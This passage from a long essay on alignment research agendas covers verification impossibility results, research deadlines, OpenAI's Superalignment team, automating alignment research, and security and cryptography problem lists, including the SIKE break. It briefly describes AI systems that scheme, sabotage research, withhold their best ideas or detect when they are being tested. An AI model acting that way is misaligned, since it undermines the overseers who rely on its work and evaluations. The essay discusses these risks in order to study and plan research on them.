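None of these people says the theorem is wrong, but they disagree about what went wrong with the programme, and this matters for anyone writing a new list. MIRI's problems may have been good ones if it only ran out of time because AI advanced too quickly. If the problems were too vague, more time would have helped only if someone had used it to restate them. Andrew Critch, who also co-wrote the logical induction paper, evidently still thinks mathematics can help, since he co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026.

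### What a negative answer settles

Hilbert counted a proof of impossibility as a solution, and alignment researchers now have several. In 2021, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argued that nobody can guarantee the total containment of a superintelligent program. Their argument relies on Turing's result about whether programs stop:

1. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always say correctly whether it would cause harm.
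2. Take any program P. Write a new program that runs P in isolation and then, if P stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when P stops.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

According to the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the researchers also concluded that people might not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived, because deciding whether a machine is more intelligent than people poses the same difficulty.

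*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines results like this with a limit on testing. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that no verifier can have all three properties if an aligned system must behave correctly on an unlimited range of inputs. A verifier can have any two, though in practice only for restricted systems or in a useless way.

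| Way of verifying | Sound | Complete | Tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solvers for neural networks | Yes | Yes, for simple requirements on limited networks | No, the time can grow exponentially |
| Tools that calculate limits on a network's outputs | Yes, for the inputs they cover | No | Yes |
| Always answering "aligned" | No | Yes | Yes |

Agarwal illustrates the limit on testing with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than its threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs.

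Suppose a tester tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but both output 1 on all nine inputs, so the tester can't tell them apart. A sound tester can't certify the misaligned system, so it has to reject the aligned one too. With these nine inputs, it must reject every aligned system.

More generally, n test inputs always leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. Agarwal places the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems in the middle of such a gap. The tester then wrongly rejects the aligned systems in half of the gap, a range at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

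The proof in this example covers only testers who see nothing but outputs and who choose their inputs before the boundary is set. A tester who knew that the boundary was 0.05 could try that one input and judge every system correctly, except one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Someone who could look inside the system could read θ directly. Nobody can read a large network's aims that easily, but the example is still a better argument for studying networks' weights, as ARC does, than for giving up.

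Agarwal's other argument also applies to verifiers that inspect a model's internals. Checking even simple properties of ordinary feedforward networks is NP-complete, so most computer scientists expect that no fast method works on every network. No method, however slow, works on every system that can run any program. Agarwal notes that this second limit does not strictly apply to today's deployed language models, because they have limited context windows and numerical precision.

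All these results concern the worst case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a universal alignment verifier as an algorithm that gives the right verdict on every program. A company needs a verdict only on its own system, and it can choose a design that is easier to check. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes a similar objection to the containment argument, pointing out that the argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety.

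Some negative results are closer to what companies do. Großmann cites work by Sarah Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. But a company's model may not resemble these.

Hilbert's tenth problem, on polynomial equations, also ended with a proof that no general method exists. Mathematicians can still solve particular equations, but Hilbert had asked about a general method, so the proof answered his question. After Agarwal's proof, someone still has to decide whether the model a company wants to release is safe. Agarwal's proof does help the company recognise false promises. If someone offers it a fast test that approves every safe system and no unsafe one, for every possible input, the company should ask what assumption the test relies on.

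### Problems that decision-makers can see

Even a method that works on real systems could do harm by making people too confident. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, made this argument in late 2025. He distinguishes "legible" problems, which company leaders and officials can understand, from "illegible" ones, which they overlook or find too obscure. Leaders are unlikely, he argues, to release a dangerous system while they can see an unsolved problem with it. Once researchers have solved the legible problems, leaders may release the system with the illegible ones unsolved.

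Suppose a company will release its system once someone solves the problems its leaders know about, which would take until 2035. Another problem, which they don't know about, would take until 2033, so it would be solved before the release. But if extra funding lets researchers solve the known problems in 2030, the company will release its system three years before anyone solves the unknown one.

Many of Dai's examples of hidden problems are philosophical, such as whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy. He mainly wants leaders to know about these problems before they decide to release a system. A list could therefore be useful even if nobody solves anything on it. Hilbert's list had no such role, because no decision to do something dangerous depended on whether the Riemann hypothesis was proved.

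One reader replied that problems which stay obscure are probably less important. If people have discussed a problem for years and nobody can explain how it would lead to a catastrophe, perhaps it wouldn't. The reader hadn't noticed many problems moving from obscure to convincing, but there is at least one good example. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues raised the possibility that models could detect when they are being tested, and ten years later this was disrupting evaluations.

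A better reply to Dai is that companies often release systems without waiting for visible problems to be solved. They have released many models that they knew would sometimes produce false statements or be jailbroken. If a company is going to release a system anyway, solving a visible problem makes the system safer without bringing the release forward. Dai's argument is therefore strongest for problems serious enough to delay a release, which are also the ones alignment researchers most want to solve.

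Work on visible problems might also help with hidden ones. For example, trustworthy AI advisers could explain obscure problems to people in charge. Dai sees some hope in this, but it depends on the advisers being good at philosophy, and whether they will be is one of his worries.

Another reader doubted that companies would use more than the parts of a solution that suited the market, even if someone gave them complete answers to the hard philosophical questions. Someone else replied that the leaders of AI companies would gladly accept a way to avoid losing control of their systems, because they would be among the victims. That reply is plausible for a problem that threatens everyone, but less so for one that mainly harms other people, like Levine's recommender that keeps users angry.

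### Whether mathematicians want solutions for their own sake

Mathematicians can also value solutions as a means to understanding rather than as ends in themselves. On 11 September 2026, Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 Fields Medallists, including himself, that objects to AI companies using mathematical problems as benchmarks. It calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding and insight.

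Famous mathematical problems have been compared to landmarks and lighthouses. In the past, a solution was a reliable sign that someone had found new ideas, because nobody could solve such a problem without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the argument, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. If AI systems produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems could rise while understanding does not, and students could miss out on that training.

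Solving a listed mathematical problem is a proxy for understanding the mathematics, and the problem can be solved without that understanding. For example, mathematicians are still working to understand the Riemann proof from November.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. Timothy Gowers, who is also a Fields medallist and whose principle about coincidences inspired ARC's conjecture, did not sign and published a post explaining why. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two other replies, including one by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind.

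Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he thinks what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians came to accept proofs that rely on computers, as well as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages and is too long for any one person to understand fully. They routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so he sees formally verified proofs by machines as an addition to their tools. If AI solves a celebrated problem easily, people learn that it was less difficult than they thought.

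The other reply is by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who agrees that understanding matters most. But he points out that universities and journals have for decades rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. He finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for producing papers efficiently.

Doğan's reply supports the medallists' description of solutions as a proxy, since mathematicians were already rewarding output before AI. Nguyen makes a good case that people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. He says less about how students will become experts if machines solve the problems they used to learn from. Someone will still need that expertise to decide which machine proofs are worth understanding.

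Mathematicians and alignment researchers can therefore both solve a listed problem without getting what they wanted from it. Mathematicians usually lose less when this happens, because a theorem with an obscure proof is still true, so they can use it immediately and look for a clearer proof later. "Logical Induction" also proves its result, with a proof much easier to follow than the Riemann one. But the paper also aims to help make AI systems reliable, and engineers would have to find a way to use the result to achieve that.

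## What a deadline changes

Mathematicians can wait for a clearer proof, but an alignment result may arrive too late for anyone to use. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline", the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how a time limit affects which research to choose. He began with a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal shows that the winner was able to do something important but didn't do it.

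The mathematician Haggstrom wrote in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014) that the remark was likely to anger mathematicians. Bostrom meant that a discovery makes information available earlier, so its value is the value of having the information in the meantime, not that their theorems were unimportant. If someone else would have proved the theorem a year later, the world had the result one year sooner because of the medallist. That extra year matters a great deal only if people use the result at once, or if it leads to further work that is both important and urgent.

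Bostrom suggested that some of the best minds should leave the "eternal questions" to more capable successors, human or artificial, and work on making sure those successors exist. He added in a footnote that he was not telling everyone to give up pure mathematics.

When Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude, Alessandro Maria Masullo already had a 900-page draft of his own, written without AI, and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still checking Masullo's draft. If it is correct, Alpöge and Claude may have brought forward the answer to a 167-year-old question by only a few months.

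Haggstrom noticed an odd consequence of this way of counting. Two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose the proof would have taken another ten years if neither group had worked on it. Each group's paper is worthless by Bostrom's measure, because the other group's proof would have appeared anyway, yet together the two papers brought the proof forward by ten years. This is less of a puzzle for problem lists. A list can influence everyone who works on a problem, so its author can compare when the result would arrive with the list and without it.

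### The value of four years

Suppose a problem list helps researchers find a result in year S instead of a later year T. If there is no deadline and the result provides the same value every year after it is found, the gain is that yearly value times T − S. Finding the result in 2056 instead of 2060 then adds as much value as finding it in 2030 instead of 2034.

A deadline changes this. In the simplest model, all that matters is whether people have the result when the deadline comes. If the deadline falls before S, the result is too late with or without the list. If it falls after T, the result is in time either way. The list helps only when the deadline falls between the two dates:

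value of the list = P(deadline falls between S and T) × V

Here V is the value of having the result by the deadline. As an illustration, suppose that from the start of 2027 there is a 10% chance each year that the deadline arrives, if it hasn't already. The chance that it has not arrived by the start of year Y is then 0.9 to the power Y − 2027. For a result that moves from the start of 2034 to the start of 2030, the list makes the difference with probability

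0.9³ − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.729 − 0.478 ≈ 25%

For a move from 2060 to 2056, the probability is

0.9²⁹ − 0.9³³ ≈ 0.047 − 0.031 ≈ 1.6%

The later move is worth about a fifteenth as much as the earlier one because the deadline will probably have passed long before 2056. This ratio depends heavily on the yearly chance of the deadline arriving, which nobody knows.

| Yearly chance of the deadline | Moving a result from 2034 to 2030 | Moving a result from 2060 to 2056 |
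|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 26% | 0.002% |

The model leaves out several factors. Engineers need time to put a result to use, and if they need two years, the 25% falls to about 20%. A result may also be useless without another one that never arrives. Some results would help companies build more capable AI as well as safer AI, so publishing them could bring the deadline closer. A list could also do more harm than good if people choose the wrong problem because of it when they might otherwise have worked on something better.

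A more basic difficulty, raised by a commenter on Haggstrom's post, is that researchers rarely know when a result will be needed. Google's first search method relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices that was then roughly ninety years old. A fifty-year delay in finding the theorem wouldn't have mattered to Google, but a two-hundred-year delay would have. Nobody could have worked this out when the theorem was new. Haggstrom replied that researchers have to set priorities under uncertainty anyway. That is true, but the uncertainty is a reason to treat numbers like those in the table as rough guides.

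### Problems that pay off early

Fermat's last theorem was open for more than 350 years, and mathematics gained ideal numbers along the way. Someone writing a list under a deadline can include few problems like that. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a project that finishes at the start of 2040 has about a 25% chance of being in time, while one that finishes at the start of 2029 has an 81% chance. The longer project is the better choice only if its result is worth more than three times as much as the shorter one's.

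A project is also more valuable if people can use it before it is finished. If half the value of the 2040 project were available by the start of 2031, its expected value would rise from 25% to about 46% of the full amount. ARC's work on estimating how neural networks behave could be useful early in this way. A method that detected rare failures a little better than sampling would be useful as soon as it worked on trained networks, even if nobody ever proved the general principle behind it. But a proof that a training method always produces honest models may not support any conclusion if one step is missing. Plemelj's solution to Hilbert's twenty-first problem had one faulty step, and the theorem it claimed to prove was false.

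Wentworth complains, however, that researchers search under the streetlight, choosing problems because they are easy to work on rather than because they matter. A deadline gives them another reason to do this, since it favours quick results.

### Research that has to be done in order

Nate Soares has used a simple model to argue that the most important alignment research may be slow however many people work on it. In his model, aligning a powerful AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, because every step within a piece depends on the one before. Researchers can work on these four pieces in parallel, but the whole job still takes at least 25 years.

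If powerful AI is 26 years away in this model, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if doing so lets researchers finish all 900 years of easily divided work. Soares uses this example to answer people who defend work that speeds up AI on the grounds that it helps alignment even more.

He thinks many people can share the work of observing how current models behave, but that finding the right concepts takes longer. It may require a new generation of researchers who grow up with a half-right theory and then see past it. He compares this to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He has also noticed that talented newcomers to alignment tend to start a new research direction instead of helping to finish someone else's.

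In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, weighed this need for an early start against a reason to wait. He compared research that must happen in stages to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish one storey before starting the next. But he was least certain about this consideration, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

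Ord's reason to wait is that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone working on a distant risk may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that doing specific research early has less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later. Early work that corrects a field's direction or brings in new people could be worth ten times as much. Writing a good problem list is this kind of work because a list is meant to direct and recruit other researchers.

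When Ord was writing, the median date for roughly human-level AI in a survey of experts was 2040. Twelve years have passed and many forecasts have moved closer, so there is much less reason to put off direct research now. The case for long projects depends on whether shorter ones could work. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a 25-year project that begins in 2027 has about a 7% chance of finishing in time. If Soares is right that nothing less will work, that project is still a better choice than a quick one that solves a problem that doesn't help.

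### When the deadline might come

Forecasters do not agree on anything close to a constant 10% a year, though that figure keeps the arithmetic simple. Ord compares several views and adds his own in his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*.

| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic | AI comparable to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 (said in early 2025) |
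| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |

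These are forecasts of different things, and none is exactly a forecast of the deadline. An alignment method might have to be ready well before any of these dates if companies are slow to change how they train their models.

Ord thinks the spread within each forecast matters more than the disagreement between them. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI very soon, gives a one in ten chance that it takes more than about 25 years. Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, with a 28% chance for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Using these numbers in the formula, a list that moves a result from January 2033 to January 2029 covers the 35% chance that AI arrives in the next term. A move from January 2037 to January 2033 covers 13%.

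Ord's own forecast is more favourable to long projects than the 10% model. He gives about a 10% chance that transformative AI is more than a century away, which a constant 10% chance each year would make almost impossible. In *Broad Timelines*, Forethought's newsletter edition of the same essay, he says he had thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He concludes that people who work on AI risk probably underrate projects that need five years or more. He also acknowledges that safety research is more neglected now than it will be later, which is a reason to do some of it now.

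In July 2026, when he recorded *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord still thought transformative AI was probably about a decade away. The mathematical results of the following months may change some minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky said the Riemann hypothesis was the result people had named in advance as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI points out that the skill needed to prove it may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a system that proved it might still struggle to plan a wedding.

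### Moving the deadline

People can also try to delay the deadline. MIRI wants AI development to stop until alignment is solved, and Ord argued in his July interview that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible.

The formula shows why slowing development is attractive. Suppose a slowdown halves the chance that the deadline arrives in any given year, from 10% to 5%. A result due at the start of 2034 then has a 70% chance of being in time instead of 48%. Without the slowdown, researchers would have to finish it almost four years sooner to have the same chance. The chance for a result due in 2060 rises from 3% to 18%, a much larger gain in proportion, so slowing down would help the long projects that a deadline otherwise rules out. It would also help every problem on the list, including any nobody has thought of yet.

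Slowing AI development to extend the deadline would require many companies and governments to cooperate. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that even if every powerful developer held back, this would only postpone the deadline. Computer chips are widespread and algorithms keep improving, so weaker groups would eventually be able to build dangerous systems too. In his view, only a complete worldwide halt to hardware and software progress would remove the deadline. A delay could still be valuable, because ten more years might let researchers finish work they otherwise couldn't.

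Slower AI progress might also slow some alignment research, if researchers need next-generation models to study or to help with their work. It would least slow the theoretical work that Soares thinks takes longest.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date.

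The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at this research as a person, and run it on a huge scale instead of solving everything itself. The team would have to find a way to train the system on tasks people can't easily judge, check the result for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and test the whole process on models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

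OpenAI said in a footnote that to succeed, the team would have to persuade other researchers in machine learning and AI safety that it had solved the problem. This is a little like the Clay Institute's requirement of general acceptance among mathematicians, except that the AI researchers had not agreed on what evidence would be convincing.

The four years would have ended in July 2027, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to that share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. One of them said the promise was unclear and could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year.

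Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions, but Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's leaders, described an approach with more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theory about future ones.

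This is weak evidence about whether four years would have been enough, since the team had less than one. It did publish a study of weaker models supervising stronger ones in December 2023. But the episode shows that a target date does not protect long-term research from a company's more immediate plans. Hilbert's problems didn't need a budget to survive, because mathematicians in many countries could work on them with pen and paper.

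### Handing over the solving

Delegating research to AI has looked much more practical since 2023, at least for problems with exact statements. The best measure is a benchmark that Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced in September. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. An AI system has one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

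OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. Four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and its total rose to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, a quarter of the total in about two months. This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from OpenAI's October release. Bloom estimated that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before August.

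The official score probably understates what the systems can do as mathematicians, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge task. An OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean. On less selective lists, AI can be cheap to run but still fails on most problems. According to the Russian report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, but could not solve problems that needed extensive new theory. That limit may not apply to newer systems, since Terence Tao had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

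If systems like these keep improving, the scarce work may be stating problems, and the deadline formula supports this. Suppose the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and AI will be able to prove a certain alignment theorem by the start of 2029 if someone has stated it exactly. A mathematician who proves it a year earlier raises the chance of having the proof before the deadline by 9 percentage points. If nobody would otherwise state the theorem in time for a proof before 2034, someone who states it soon enough for AI to prove it in 2029 raises that chance by about 33 points.

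Good problem statements are expensive to produce, even in mathematics. Epoch AI's main cost for its separate benchmark *Open Problems* (unrelated to Muehlhauser's 2011 post of the same name) is paying mathematicians, because formulating the problems and writing programs to check answers takes a lot of work. AI can draft questions, as it did for Levine, but someone still has to decide which answers would matter.

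People may not keep this part of the work. Yu Deng, one of the mathematicians behind the 2025 result on Hilbert's sixth problem, expects people to supply new theories and ideas while AI fills in technical details. Jacob Tsimerman doubts this. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he recalls that people once said AI would never do mathematics at all, and later that it would never do research mathematics.

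### Whether alignment research can be delegated

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives the most detailed analysis of how delegating alignment research to AI could fail. Carlsmith aims for AI systems that safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building them should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, and that success would provide far more research in the time available.

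Carlsmith worries most about evaluation, because it is hard to train or improve a system at a task if nobody can tell good work from bad. He is optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. Anthropic's automated researchers did experimental work, and an AI system that proves a theorem about debate would be doing formal work. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where the main test is whether people find an argument convincing after thinking about it. Human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good.

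People can judge the process that produced a piece of work as well as the work itself. A reader may trust a difficult textbook partly because they know that competent, honest people wrote it. It is harder to trust an AI system in this way, because it may have learned to produce whatever earns a good grade. A scheming system, one that secretly seeks power, could sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas.

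On this analysis, the idea that people should state the problems and let AI solve them is half right. A proof checker can catch a false proof from a badly behaved system, but choosing the right definition of honesty is conceptual research, where evaluation is weakest. Faster proofs could also make a faulty definition more damaging. When proofs took decades, people had time to notice that they were asking the wrong question. An AI system might prove the wrong theorem in a day and give a company false confidence.

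Carlsmith hopes to work up to the conceptual part in stages. Automated researchers would first do a large amount of experimental work, including on better ways to supervise AI and detect scheming, and people would then use those methods to evaluate conceptual research. This raises Soares's question of how long each stage takes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that, in research generally, two teams that do the same work produce no more knowledge than one, so extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. A million copies of an automated researcher could face the same limit. They might still get through each stage faster than people, and they wouldn't need to wait for a new generation to grow up, so Soares's 25 years may be far too long for them.

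Carlsmith also lists more practical failures. There may be too few examples of good alignment research to train on, or developers may not invest enough computing power, money and staff, as Superalignment's former members say happened to them. Even excellent automated researchers could arrive too late to finish the work. He thinks AI developers would therefore have to delay building more capable systems while the research is done, and he worries that it would be hard to get them to wait for long.

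## Problem lists in cryptography and computer security

Researchers in computer security and cryptography also work against deadlines and opponents. When they block one kind of attack, attackers look for another, and the systems they protect keep changing. These conditions are closer to those of alignment research than anything in pure mathematics is. Both security and cryptography also have long experience publishing problems for others to solve.

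### Three security lists

The INFOSEC Research Council, a group of US agencies that fund information security research, released a list of twelve hard problems in 1999. Its *Hard Problem List* (2005) replaced these with eight. The council later went dormant, and the National Academies published the third list, *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025), which has ten problems. The National Academies date the first list to 1995, but according to Maughan's *Infosec Research Council Hard Problems List* (2006), the council has existed only since 1996.

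The council explained how it had revised the items from 1999. The matches with 2025 in this table are more approximate.

| Subject | 1999 | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building secure systems | Two items, on developing systems and on combining parts | One item | Two items again, plus one on supply chains |
| Measuring security | Metrics for security | Metrics for whole organisations | Risk assessment and trust |
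| Detecting attacks and responding | Two items | Insider threats; tracing attackers | Part of operational security |
| Secret communication | Communications security | Narrowed to proving identity and keeping services available | No item of its own |
| Attacks that block a service | Denial of service | Narrowed to time-critical systems | No item of its own |
| Tracing where information came from | No item | Information provenance | Widened to include social media and disinformation |
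| Privacy | No item | Security with privacy | No item of its own |
| Incentives, human behaviour, connected machinery and AI | No items | No items | Four items |

The council divided the other five items from 1999 among the new ones. It warned that an item missing from the new list had not necessarily been solved. Sometimes the council kept only the hardest part of an old item. Intrusion detection, for example, became partly a problem about insiders, because five years of work had shown that the general methods missed whole classes of attack. In other cases, researchers had answered the hardest questions, but the expensive work of turning the answers into products had only just begun.

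Each entry in the 2005 list had a paragraph on how to measure progress, and some of the proposed measures are quite usable. To test whether defenders understand an attack, a red team playing the enemy would attack a working system. Researchers would then measure how much the system's work suffered and how reliably the defenders identified the attacker. But the council admitted that it had no proven measures for privacy.

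For measuring security as a whole, the council adopted the Computing Research Association's goal that, within ten years, people should be able to calculate the risks to information systems at least as well as financial risks. This standard was lower than it seemed, since many banks' risk models failed badly in 2008. The council also saw a difficulty with the goal, because changing a single bit can turn a very secure program into a completely insecure one, whereas financial models mostly deal with quantities that change more smoothly.

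Nobody met that goal. In 2025 the National Academies still found few reliable, repeatable measures that predict how secure a system will be. An engineer can calculate a rope's strength and then pull on the rope to check, but has no similar test for the security of a computer system. The goal came from a 2003 conference, and Georgia Tech reports that the original participants met again in 2023 to grade the results. Computer scientists had not fully achieved any of the conference's four grand challenges, one of which was to eradicate widespread viruses, spam and denial-of-service attacks within a decade. But because the goals had deadlines, people could tell that they had missed them.

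### What the 2025 authors concluded

The National Academies concluded that many problems from the earlier lists remain unsolved in practice, and that larger and more connected systems have made them worse. They also found progress. They regard secure communication channels as largely solved as a research problem, although people still set them up badly. Denial-of-service attacks no longer seriously threaten large service providers, but small ones usually lack the technology and scale to protect themselves equally well.

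According to the National Academies, people usually make incremental progress on security problems and rarely solve them outright. Passwords are their example. Experts long recommended complicated passwords that users had to change often, and many people thought a login could be secure or easy to use, but not both. Experiments then showed that a longer phrase could be both secure and memorable. The finding improved official advice but didn't solve the problem of identifying users.

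The earlier lists probably influenced funding. People who had worked on them told the National Academies that officials used the lists to defend grants, and the US Department of Homeland Security drew on both lists for *A Roadmap for Cybersecurity Research* in 2009. Their effect on security is harder to judge, because researchers might have worked on many of the same problems anyway.

The 2025 list extends beyond research to questions such as how the law can hold suppliers responsible for insecure products without discouraging innovation. This wider scope makes sense if companies ignore defences that already exist, but it also makes the items vaguer. The National Academies describe their ten problems as well defined, yet their later chapter *The Producer Perspective* calls the list "a tidy taxonomy" that does not name the specific problems whose solution would be significant progress. The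 AI2050 list also leaves researchers to identify such problems themselves.

Researchers funded by the US National Security Agency had already tried a narrower list of five problems in 2012. According to CPS-VO's *Hard Problems in Security Science*, they wanted the problems to be "crisply stated and well scoped" so that people could assess progress. One was to find measures that predict security, and the more careful wording evidently did not make it easy.

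### The competition for new encryption

The 2005 list warned that quantum computers might eventually break widely used encryption. In 2016 NIST, the US standards institute, invited cryptographers to submit replacements that would run on ordinary computers but resist attacks from quantum ones.

This work must be finished well before anyone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's encryption, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. If medical records must stay secret for 20 years and hospitals need 10 years to change their software, the hospitals have to start at least 30 years before such a computer arrives, and nobody knows when that will be.

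NIST published its requirements before anyone submitted a method. They included what an attacker may do, which cryptographers describe as a game. For a method of sending secret keys, the game goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker receives the public key, which anyone can use for encryption.
2. The attacker chooses encrypted messages and sees what they decrypt to, up to 2⁶⁴ times.
3. A referee gives the attacker an encrypted secret key, along with either that same key or a random string, and flips a coin to decide which.
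4. The attacker may request more decryptions, though not of the referee's message, and then guesses how the coin landed.

A random guess is right half the time. An attacker breaks the method by guessing correctly noticeably more often than that, using less computing power than NIST's security levels require. At level 1, an attack should be at least as hard as finding a key for the standard cipher AES-128 by searching its 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

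Anyone could enter, but entrants had to publish full details and working code. NIST accepted 69 candidates for the first round in 2017, and cryptographers around the world tried to break them. After each round NIST dropped some candidates and let people keep attacking the rest. In July 2022 it chose four methods to standardise and kept four others for a fourth round.

NIST published its first standards from the competition in 2024. The next year it chose a backup method, based on different mathematics, in case someone breaks the main method for sending keys. NIST keeps a backup because its acceptance of a method is always provisional, whereas mathematicians don't normally keep a second theorem in reserve.

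### How SIKE failed

SIKE was one of four candidates that advanced to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* showed how to recover SIKE's secret keys with an ordinary computer.

SIKE is based on SIDH, a method David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. SIDH lets two people, Alice and Bob, agree on a key while someone else reads all their messages. They start from a public elliptic curve, which is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x in a finite number system. Bob's secret is a route from this curve to another one, made of many small maps called isogenies. He publishes the curve where the route ends. Finding the route given only its two ends appears to be very hard.

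But Alice needs a little more information to combine her secret route with his, so Bob also publishes where his route takes two particular points on the starting curve. Castryck and Decru used this extra information to find Bob's route.

Each isogeny has a whole number called its degree. Every step of Bob's route has degree 3, so k steps together have degree 3ᵏ. The attack goes as follows:

1. Guess the first few steps of Bob's route, which leaves k steps still unknown.
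2. Construct a helper map of degree c, chosen so that c + 3ᵏ is a power of 2.
3. Use the published points to glue the curve at the end of the helper map to the curve Bob published. This produces a two-dimensional object. Then apply a chain of further maps to it.
4. If the guess was right, the object splits back into two curves at the end of the chain. This follows from a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. If the guess was wrong, the object almost certainly does not split, so try another guess.
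5. Keep the correct steps and guess the next one.

Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE can check a guess about the first part of Bob's route without guessing the rest. In SIKEp751, the version meant to be strongest, the route has 239 steps with three choices at each, which makes 3²³⁹, or about 10¹¹⁴, possible routes. Castryck and Decru had to guess the first six steps together, which gave 3⁶ = 729 possibilities and took about 14 hours. They could then guess one step at a time, so the whole attack needed at most roughly 729 + 3 × 233 ≈ 1,400 tests.

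They gave these times for a single processor core:

| Version of SIKE | Intended NIST level | Time to recover a key |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

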